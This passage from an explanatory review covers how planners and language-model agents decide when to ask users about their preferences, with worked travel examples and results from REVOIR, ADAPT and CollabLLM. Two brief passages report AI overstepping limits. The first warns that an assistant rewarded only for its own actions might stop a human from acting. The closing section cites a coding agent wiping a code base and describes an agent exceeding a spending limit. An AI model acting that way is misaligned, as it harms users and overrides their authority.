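| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

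The best version of PPO used extra training signals and rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. A shared reward removes this incentive because it also counts what the human does.

The human model had a large effect on the results, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Models that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than real people, with one finishing 99% of the house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, with one finishing 41%. The best compromise combined imitation with search. It finished 75% and still predicted actions well, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the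 final assistant.

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the human expert 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

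This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated preference while helping, without a separate phase of questions. But the participants had a specific house to build, so nobody had to form a preference along the way or choose between designs they could not rank. The comparison also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots on people's judgements, because it does not easily fit a two-player game.

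Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way, with chat messages as actions and another language model simulating the user, but they have not tested this. A traveller's goals are harder to list than the blocks of a house, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that existing solvers cannot handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, therefore considers only a few possible intentions and plans only a step or two ahead.

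## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

For the night coach, the planner had only one question to consider. Usually it could ask many, and each one takes time to answer. It has to estimate how much each answer would improve the plan, and stop asking when the improvement is no longer worth the traveller's time.

### Kinds of question

| Kind | Example | Effort | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | "How many units of cost is a unit of time worth to you?" | high | she makes up a number |
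| Bound on a value | "Is a unit of time worth at least 2 units of cost to you?" | moderate | she answers wrongly if her number is close to 2 |
| Comparison of plans | "Would you rather have p1 or p7?" | grows with the length of the plans | she overlooks a detail |
| Feature | "Do you mind travelling at night?" | low | her answer is too general |
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | varies | she forgets something, or the planner misunderstands her |

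In a 2009 paper, Regan and Boutilier ask about bounds on single rewards, since people find these questions easier to answer than stating an exact reward. The planner can turn such a question into a standard gamble, in which the person compares an outcome she would get for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst outcome. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, and she prefers the certain outcome to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best, its utility is at least 0.6. To answer, she has to think about odds but doesn't have to put a number on her preference.

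Comparing whole policies avoids the confusion between immediate reward and long-term value that made the hub airport look too good. Regan and Boutilier warn that such comparisons are demanding, and that descriptions of single trips may contain irrelevant detail. They suggest summaries that count the relevant events. A traveller might then compare two changes and a night away with four changes and no night away. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2007) combines questions about whole outcomes with local questions about a few attributes at a time.

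The answer to a question about one feature can change the planner's estimates of many rewards at once. If a tourist likes the outdoors, Lindsay and colleagues' tour guide treats parks, gardens and zoos as appealing too, although some people like parks and dislike zoos. Only the last kind of question in the table, the open question, can reveal a concern that is missing from the planner's model. The other kinds ask about things already in it.

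### What an answer is worth

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, defines the expected value of information of a question as the difference between the value of the best decision with the answer and without it:

value of q = Σ P(a) · max over π of E[V(π) | a] − max over π of E[V(π)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. This value cannot be negative. Let π₀ be the policy the planner would choose without asking. It can still choose π₀ after any answer, so for every a

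max over π of E[V(π) | a] ≥ E[V(π₀) | a]

Averaging both sides over the answers turns the right-hand side into E[V(π₀)], the value of not asking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves the same for a planner that learns the whole reward function. The result assumes that getting the answer takes no time, money or effort and that the planner interprets it correctly. A planner that believes a false answer can end up worse off.

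Information gain measures something else, the expected fall in the planner's uncertainty about the person's preferences. Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. If the traveller always answers a yes-or-no question correctly and says yes with probability p, the gain is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely.

In the seven-plan example with w uniform between 0 and 1, the planner books p7 if it does not ask, for an expected burden of 8.5. Suppose it asks whether w is above 1/2. If she says no, the average weight is 1/4 and p7 is still best, with a burden of 6.75. If she says yes, the average is 3/4 and p3 is best, with a burden of 9. Asking lowers the expected burden to 7.875, so the question is worth 0.625.

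Asking whether w is above 2/3 is better. If the answer is no, which has probability 2/3, p7 has an expected burden of 7.33. If the answer is yes, w averages 5/6 and p1 has a burden of 7.5. The overall expected burden falls to 7.39.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Plan after no | Plan after yes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 1/3? | 0.92 | p7 | p7 or p3 | 0 |
| Is w above 1/2? | 1.00 | p7 | p3 | 0.625 |
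| Is w above 2/3? | 0.92 | p7 | p1 | 1.11 |
| Do you prefer p1 to p7? | 0.86 | p7 | p1 | 1.14 |

Learning w exactly would be worth 1.18. The most informative question is worth little more than half as much as the two below it. Asking about 1/3 is as informative as asking about 2/3 but is worthless, because p7 is among the best plans whatever she answers.

Asking the traveller to choose between p1 and p7 is worth at least as much as any yes-or-no question. After any such question, the planner picks one plan for a yes and another for a no, and the traveller would do at least as well by choosing between those two plans herself. An earlier section found that p1 and p7 are the best pair to offer her. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) studies the general link between good recommendations and good questions.

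### When to use information gain

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the gap between a question's information and its value can be arbitrarily large, using a problem in which two unknown facts matter to very different degrees. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one adds 0.1 to her burden. There is also a 10% chance that she cannot manage stairs, in which case a route with stairs would add 10. Asking about the seat yields 1 bit and is worth 0.05. Asking about the stairs yields only 0.47 bits but is worth 1, twenty times as much. If the seat mattered less, the gap would widen, but each answer would still carry the same information.

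Some facts about a person never affect the decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards, points out that an agent should never ask about states it cannot avoid. If every trip starts with the same tram ride, how much the traveller dislikes that ride makes no difference to the plan.

Even so, researchers often choose questions by information gain. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) calls it the state of the art for learning rewards from comparisons, but notes that it may be the wrong aim when the goal is not low uncertainty about the parameters. One reason to use it is that the planner may not know which decisions are coming. Whether w is above 1/3 doesn't matter for these seven plans, but it may matter on another route.

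Choosing questions by information gain can also make them easier for people to answer. The 2020 paper *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* compares it with volume removal, a method that tries to rule out as many of the possible reward functions as it can. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. Volume removal sometimes showed them two options they could not tell apart. Information gain avoids such pairs because the person would choose between them at random whatever she wants, so her answer would reveal nothing about her preferences.

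A system can use the same measure to choose between kinds of feedback. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the system chose demonstrations at first, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. But the measure is information per answer, which doesn't account for time, and a demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison.

### Questions that reduce regret

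Both measures so far need a probability distribution over preferences. Regan and Boutilier choose questions with only the feasible set, using upper and lower bounds on each reward. They test two rules for deciding which reward to ask about:

- **Halve largest gap** picks the reward with the widest gap between its bounds.
- **Current solution** first multiplies each gap by how often a policy collects that reward. It does this for the policy with the smallest largest regret and for the adversary's policy, and picks the largest product.

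Under both rules, the planner asks whether the reward is above the midpoint of its bounds, so any answer halves the gap. Suppose the bounds on the value of an airport lounge are 10 apart and those on a rail connection are 4 apart. If neither policy visits the lounge, and one of them uses the connection 0.9 times on average, the products are 10 × 0 = 0 and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The planner therefore asks about the lounge under the first rule and about the connection under the second.

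Regan and Boutilier tried both rules on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution rule, the planner needed fewer than 100 questions on average to bring minimax regret to zero, which proves that its policy is optimal. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 and used the rest to complete the proof. At the end, the gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original total. With the other rule, the planner learned more about the rewards, cutting this total to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

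In the earlier problem with two servers, the planner asked about roughly 12% of the state-action pairs with the current-solution rule, but about 68% when maximin policies guided the rule. More surprisingly, on the random MDPs the regret-based questions soon led to better worst-case values than the maximin-based ones, although worst-case value is what maximin optimises. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) extends the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts, and tests it on problems in computing and assistive technology.

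Asking about the midpoint is only a rule of thumb. With a single unknown weight, the planner asks whether w is above 1/2 under both rules. If she says yes, the planner's best choice is p3, which may still lose up to 3. If the planner had instead asked her to choose between p1 and p7 and booked the one she picked, it would have lost at most 0.71.

### Questions that help only together

So far, the planner has judged each question as if it were the last. Boutilier shows how this can go wrong. In a version of his example adapted for the traveller, six hotels stand in a ring. She would love two neighbouring hotels and dislike the other four, but the planner doesn't know which two. It can book a safe seventh hotel, which she would find fairly good, or one of six deals, each of which puts her in one of two neighbouring hotels by chance. On average, a hotel she loves has utility 0.95, one she dislikes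 0.05 and the safe one 0.75.

Suppose the planner asks whether she would love hotel 6. If she says yes, her other favourite is hotel 5 or hotel 1. The deal for hotels 5 and 6 is worth 0.95 if those are her two favourites and 0.5 if not, which averages 0.725. If she says no, four pairs remain and no deal is worth more than 0.5. The planner books the safe hotel either way, so the question has no value. The same is true of asking about any other hotel, so a planner that looks only one question ahead asks nothing.

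But two or three questions always identify the pair. If she says yes to hotel 6, the planner asks about hotel 5. If she says no, it asks about hotel 4 and then asks one more question. The planner asks 2.67 questions on average and raises her utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, so the net gain is about 0.15 if she makes no mistakes. Information gain does not have this problem, since asking about hotel 6 yields 0.92 bits.

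Boutilier's remedy is to treat the whole series of questions as a POMDP, as in an assistance game, except that the planner only asks questions until it makes a final decision and stops. The value of a belief b about the person's preferences is the larger of

the expected utility of the best decision under b

and

max over q of [ −c(q) + γ · Σ P(a | q, b) · V(b after a) ]

where c(q) is the cost of question q. The second expression values a question by everything the planner can do after hearing the answer, including asking more. The method also allows for wrong answers, for which Boutilier assumes a fixed error rate.

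The problem can't be solved exactly because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and questions, so Boutilier approximated the value function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the calculation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The planner could do this calculation before interacting with the user, then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It generally asked few questions, but the approximation was rough enough that it often looped or asked nonsensical questions.

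### Asking during the search for a plan

People may find it hard to state useful preferences before they know which choices the planner will face. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner, PGPlanner, that asks for preferences while it builds the plan. PGPlanner breaks a task into smaller tasks. For example, it splits building a house into building the foundation, walls and roof, then splits building the foundation into digging, laying steel bars and pouring concrete. There are often several ways, called methods, to break down a task.

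For each method, PGPlanner simulates a few steps ahead and computes

score = 1/D + 1/L + A

where D is the number of goals still unmet, L is the length of the plan so far, and A is the number of the expert's preferences that favour the method minus the number that oppose it. It turns the scores into probabilities with the noisy-choice formula and asks the expert if their entropy is above 0.5. With two methods and natural logarithms, it asks unless one of them has a probability of at least about 80%. The expert replies with a rule, such as "if there is space on the table, put blocks there instead of stacking them", which PGPlanner also applies to later choices.

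Das and colleagues compared PGPlanner with planning without preferences, stating all preferences at the start, and asking at random moments. On 12 standard kinds of problem, PGPlanner solved the most problems within ten minutes and found the shortest plans on average. When a preference it had asked for applied to a choice, that preference changed the planner's decision 86.9% of the time, compared with 77.2% for preferences stated at the start. The difference was large for the card game Freecell (92% against 71%) but only one percentage point for three of the other kinds of problem. PGPlanner collected 80% of its preferences in the first 60% of the plan. Das and colleagues argue that asking early is better because an early mistake affects more of the remaining steps.

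These results are better evidence about search than about personal taste, because the preferences were advice on how to find short plans quickly and the researchers played the expert themselves. Entropy is also an imperfect signal for when to ask. If two methods are equally good, their entropy is at its maximum, so PGPlanner asks a question whose answer may not improve the plan.

Lindsay and colleagues ask questions even later, while the plan is being carried out. Their tour guide can ask a tourist in a museum whether they like museums, and then choose the remaining stops. Each question is an action with a cost, and the plan branches on the answer. Their system uses a planner that treats the answer to a question as something it can choose. Without a correction, the planner would take a tourist to the pub and then assume that the tourist is sociable, without asking. To prevent this, they give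 a stop a lower value until the answer is known. If the pub is worth 40 to sociable tourists and 20 to others, it counts as 30 or 20 until then.

In four domains with simulated users, asking lowered the total cost of the plans by 6.6% to 9.9% compared with planning for the average user. The planner did better when it could ask at any time. In one domain, where a rover works for an operator with particular interests, asking reduced the cost by 9.4% if the rover could ask anywhere, and by 6.7% if it could ask about rocks only where there were rocks. By the time a question becomes relevant, the planner has already made some of its choices, though the person may find it more natural to be asked then.

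### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the best remaining question is worth less than it costs. If a question costs 1.12, the planner should ask the traveller to choose between p1 and p7, which is worth 1.14, but should not ask whether w is above 2/3, which is worth 1.11. If every question costs more than 1.18, the planner should ask nothing, because even knowing w exactly would be worth no more than 1.18.

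After she has chosen between p1 and p7, all further questions together are worth less than 0.04 on average. Her two earlier rough statements, which put the weight w between 0.5 and 10/13, also leave little to gain from asking more. Given them, learning the exact weight is worth only 0.29, so most planners should book p7.

The hotel example shows that this rule can stop too early. A planner can avoid this by also checking the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on the benefit of any series of questions. If that limit is below the burden of one question, the planner can safely stop. If it is well above, the planner should look two or three questions ahead before stopping. A planner without a probability distribution can stop when minimax regret falls below an amount the person would not mind losing.

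Whether to ask also depends on the number of future trips. If each question carries a penalty of 2, asking one to choose between p1 and p7 is not worthwhile for a single trip. If she makes the same trip twice and her weight stays the same, the answer is worth 2.29, so the planner should ask.

All these rules need a number for the burden of asking, and this is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Boutilier includes the time and mental effort of answering. Lindsay and colleagues mention work in social robotics that assigns each question a level of annoyance and looks for the best series of questions within a limit on total annoyance. The burden also depends on when the planner asks. A question that takes the traveller five seconds at breakfast is a much greater burden if it wakes her on the night train. Many models ignore this for simplicity and treat every question as equally burdensome.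 A planner can reduce the burden by saving up questions that are not urgent, or by learning from something the traveller does anyway. Lindsay and colleagues give the example of a guide who sees that a tourist looks tired and suggests a café.

### Wrong answers and "no preference"

Wrong answers reduce the value of a question by an amount that depends on when they happen. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer to "p1 or p7?" with the same probability whatever her weight.

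| Error rate | Value of asking | Plan if she says p1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.14 | p1 |
| 5% | 0.73 | p1 |
| 10% | 0.40 | p3 |
| 20% | 0 | p7 |

At 10%, the planner hedges by booking p3 when she says p1, because she may have meant p7. At 20%, her answer doesn't change what it books, so it should not have asked.

A fixed error rate is too pessimistic if she errs mostly when the plans are close in value. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the question is still worth 1.08. Regan and Boutilier's method does not account for wrong answers, which they left to future work.

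Letting people decline to choose prevents some errors. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) offers "about equal" as a third answer to comparisons, which consistently reduced wrong answers in simulations. The new answer was also informative, since learning was worse when the system ignored it in three of four tasks, which involved driving, tossing an object and controlling a robot. For instance, if the traveller cannot feel differences in burden smaller than 1 and says that p3 and p7 are about equal, her weight is between 0.6 and 0.73. Either definite answer would have left a wider range.

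Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is very close to the number in the question. This inference is right for someone with a settled weight, but not for someone who cannot compare the plans. Suppose the traveller accepts every weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The planner asks whether w is above 0.7, and she says she is not sure. The planner then puts w between, say, 0.68 and 0.72. Plan p3 is best at all those weights, so the planner stops asking and books p3 as though she preferred it to p7. If she had been able to give the separate answer for incomparable plans suggested earlier, the planner could have stopped asking just as soon and shown her both.

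## How well language-model agents ask

A language-model agent also has to choose between asking and acting, but it starts from a request in ordinary language. If the traveller writes "book me a sensible trip to Lyon", the agent has no list of possible weights or questions. It has to work out what she might mean, what it could ask, and how each answer would change the booking. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier robot planners, from 2022 and 2023, that asked an expert for the next action or asked when they were unsure of the goal. More recent tests measure whether agents ask about preferences and whether the answers lead to better results.

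### Two tests with hidden intentions

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that have several correct answers, depending on what the person asking has in mind. For example, the actor who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* is Edmund Gwenn if she means the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough if she means the 1994 remake. The paper calls an assumption like "she means the 1947 film" a condition. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators corrected them. The first version had 200 questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a later version with 2,000. In their test, one language model plays a user with a particular condition in mind, and another scores the agent's final answer from 0 to 1.

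ADAPT is a text simulation of a home in which an agent prepares one of eight breakfasts for one of 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The agent's questions are answered by a language model that knows the user's preferences, and short programs then calculate the share of relevant preferences the agent met.

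This score also depends on how well the agent cooks. If it doesn't make the tea, it fails every preference about tea. Patel and colleagues gave one agent the full list of preferences, and it met only 65.5% of them. Sometimes it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but didn't butter it. An agent that never asked met about 28%, because some of its default choices happened to suit the user.

When the same model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) could decide whether to ask, it asked 2.3 questions per breakfast and met about 34% of the preferences. When it had to ask before every action, it asked 22 questions per breakfast and met about 51%. It wasted some of those 22 questions on facts it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

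### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, needs no training. It uses a language model for each part of the value-of-information calculation:

1. **Guess the intention.** The model lists several things the user might mean, five in the question-answering test. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
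2. **Value acting now.** The model drafts an answer or plan and scores it against each guess. The weighted average of these scores, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. **Value asking.** The model proposes several questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. REVOIR averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
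4. **Compare.** REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting also brings information. REVOIR then adds to the value of acting

(1 − largest weight) × (expected score after a correction − cost of the correction)

The first factor roughly estimates the chance that the user will object. If an agent gives 90% of the weight to one guess, the estimate is one in ten.

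Suppose REVOIR puts 60% weight on the traveller wanting p7 and 40% on her wanting p1. The right plan scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Answering a question or writing a correction subtracts 0.1 from the score.

| Situation | Value of acting | Value of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is final | 0.60 | 0.90 | ask |
| She can correct it without a fee | 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 | 0.90 | book p7 |
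| She can correct it, but loses a fee worth 0.3 | 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.90 | ask |

As with the night coach, acting first is better when mistakes are easy to undo. In the question-answering test, the only harm from a wrong answer was the extra words needed to correct it, as in the second row, so the results may not apply to bookings with cancellation fees.

### Results on ambiguous questions

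The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. ReAct is a common method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step and decides when to ask. "Ask until confident" uses REVOIR's guesses but stops asking once the weights are concentrated enough. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values information gain instead of better answers. REVOIR and REIGN use the smallest word budget tested.

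| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Correctness | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |

The differences in correctness are small. Even an agent that saw the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62. REVOIR's advantage here is that it takes less of the user's time, reaching about the same correctness as ReAct with half the questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, REVOIR gave better final answers than ReAct. REIGN and the confidence rule came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

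REVOIR was also the only method that took advantage of corrections. When the small model's users could correct it, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total at six of the seven word budgets. The other methods needed more because they kept asking questions and received corrections as well.

These savings require more computation. REVOIR used between 11,000 and 22,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), while ReAct used 2,600. The extra computation may be worthwhile when the user's time is valuable, but it could make the agent slow to reply.

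### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct agents on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it responds. Above the "low" level, the agents asked very few questions, and their answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra effort to write a better answer to the request as they understand it, without considering whether that understanding is right.

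Training may be part of the cause. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that the usual training on human feedback rewards a model for its immediate response. A question contains no answer, so it tends to look worse than a confident guess, even if it would lead to a much better result one message later.

However, asking is not always the best response to ambiguity. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask. For the question about Santa, it listed four versions of the film with the actor in each. The scoring did not penalise length, so an answer that covered every likely meaning did well. Li and colleagues had found a related effect, in which models scored 20% higher when they identified the possible conditions before answering. This is the same idea as showing the traveller several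 plans. It works when each possible answer takes only a line, but an agent cannot book four trips and let her pick one afterwards.

### Results in the kitchen

REVOIR's largest gains were on ADAPT. In the table, Reflection-DPO is the model that Patel and colleagues trained to ask questions. "Known users" are the 12 whose preferences were available for training or as examples, and "new users" are the other four. The groups rotated so that each user was new once.

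| Agent | Preferences met, known users | Preferences met, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR beat the trained model by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new users is more meaningful because, for known users, the examples included the user's own list of preferences, although the prompt did not identify which list was theirs.

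Most of the gain seems to come from how REVOIR represents its guesses. In one version, each guess was a complete set of preferences. Without examples, this version met only 33% to 36% of the preferences, about the same as ReAct, even though it compared the value of asking with the value of acting. The version in the table gives each preference its own probability, such as 72% for butter over oil, so one answer can change that estimate without making the agent discard a whole set of preferences. The rule for when to ask therefore helps little if the agent has a poor list of what the user might want.

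The table also combines two set-ups. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other agents' results from the earlier paper, in which agents could ask questions while they cooked. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before carrying out a full plan. The researchers consider this a disadvantage, since REVOIR could not ask about something it discovered halfway through. But planning the whole breakfast at once might also have helped it leave out fewer steps, and they do not report how REVOIR would have done without asking any questions.

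REVOIR stopped after two questions even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005, on a scale where meeting every preference scores 1. It must have estimated that a third question would add almost nothing. An open question about toppings can reveal several preferences, so two may sometimes be enough. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would have asked nothing in the earlier hotel example, where questions helped only in combination.

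### When questions become expensive

In January 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues tested a similar method in *Value of Information*. Their agent also asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It chooses from questions and actions that the researchers wrote in advance. Users give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers and cannot correct the result. This setup makes the decision to ask easier to study, but it doesn't test whether the agent can think of a good question.

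The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a person would choose, and shopping from a request with some details removed. Guessing the animal correctly scored 1 and a correct diagnosis scored 10. Suppose asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score and raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 65%. That increase adds 0.05 to the expected score for the animal and 0.5 for the disease, so the agent should ask only about the disease. A rule that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence would treat the two cases alike.

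Dong and colleagues compared their agent with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until they were confident enough. They tuned these other agents separately for each task and cost, but did not tune their own. Their agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the combined results for animals and diseases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

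| Cost of each question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty per question was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method asked anyway and lost almost a full point. A perfect estimate of each question's value would have prevented this. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. An agent that overestimates what it will learn asks too many questions, and it loses the most when the penalty for each one is high. The method is therefore least reliable for users who hate interruptions.

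### Training models to ask

A model can also learn when to ask, so it does not have to simulate answers during each conversation. Patel and colleagues used a teacher model that knew the user's preferences and a student model that did not. When the teacher chose a different action from the student, such as adding almonds to the cereal, the student generated a question that would have helped it predict that action. The question went into the training data if it made the student sufficiently more likely to predict the teacher's action. Otherwise, the student usually learned to copy the action.

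Trained without the questions, the student did worse than an agent that never asks, meeting only 17.5% of known users' preferences, because it had learned to imitate a teacher whose information it lacked. Trained with the questions, it met 44.1%. It also learned to ask more when more preferences applied, but still asked more than necessary because training didn't penalize questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted this training to ambiguous questions, and the trained model scored lower than one that answered directly. This is weak evidence against the original method because they changed the training procedure and had few training examples, but it suggests that learning to ask questions in one task doesn't transfer easily to another.

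In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues train a model to consider the rest of the conversation when it responds. For each possible response, they simulate a few further turns with a language model playing the user, then score the conversation for task success and engagement, with a penalty for length. CollabLLM looks ahead only during training, whereas REVOIR does so each time it has to decide.

The table compares an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the same model instructed to ask questions, and one of the trained versions. All three worked with simulated users.

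| Measure | Ordinary | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Only telling the model to ask helped somewhat, but it then sometimes asked unnecessarily. Averaged over the three tasks, the trained version did 18.5% better in relative terms than the model told to ask. The absolute gains were about 2 to 4 points.

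In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) judge each question in their training data by the response the model can give after the user answers it. They report that this works better than judging each message alone, and that it can teach a model when a question is worth asking.

### Evidence from people

Most of these results come from tests in which a language model plays the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by asking nine people from their university to read conversations and decide whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulation in 72 of 89 cases. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Real users may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated one, so a question that looks valuable in the test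 may be unnecessary for them.

Real users also give careless answers. In another test, the simulated user replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave the best final answers with both models tested, even though its model of the user did not include such replies.

The simulated users in these tests have a fixed intention or a fixed list of preferences. ADAPT allows some flexibility, since the model playing the user may pick arbitrarily and tell the robot that other options would also be fine. But no simulated user is unable to rank two breakfasts, or discovers what she wants by seeing what is available. The tests therefore measure how well agents uncover unknown preferences and give little information about how they handle incomplete ones.

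The strongest evidence from people comes from Wu and colleagues, who had 201 crowd workers write documents with an anonymous assistant. Those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The time saving matters because a more talkative assistant could easily have slowed them down. But these workers were already conversing with the assistant, so the result may not apply to an agent that works alone for an hour and has to decide whether to interrupt someone who is busy.

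None of these studies measured how often agents in everyday use stop to ask or how often users interrupt them. Such counts would be hard to interpret, because few interruptions could mean the agent is doing well or nobody is watching. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), argues that accuracy on recorded data does not predict whether an agent will be useful in practice, and that acceptance rates are not enough either. Researchers would need to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent. Most of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current agents.

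### Preference and permission

An agent that fails to ask can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the traveller has told the planner to book any trip that costs up to 15. If it books p3 when she would have preferred p7, it has misjudged her preference but followed her instructions. If it books p1 for 25 because it is sure she is in a hurry, it has spent more than she allowed, which is a mistake even if she likes the trip.

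The tests above measure only the first kind of mistake. They count correct answers, preferences met or points earned, but don't separately measure whether the agent did something it was not allowed to do. This second kind of mistake can be serious. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run.

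Tang and colleagues propose an agent that tracks a user's preferences separately from the permissions she has given it. The agent assigns probabilities to what she wants and updates them with everything she says and does. It also keeps a record of what she has authorised, for what purpose and until when. This record changes only when she makes a verified decision to grant, change or withdraw permission. If she accepted the last three expensive trips, the agent may conclude that she likes fast trains, but her spending limit stays at 15.

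The agent then compares the value of asking, acting and waiting only for actions the record allows. So it must ask the traveller before booking p1, however confident it is that she would agree.
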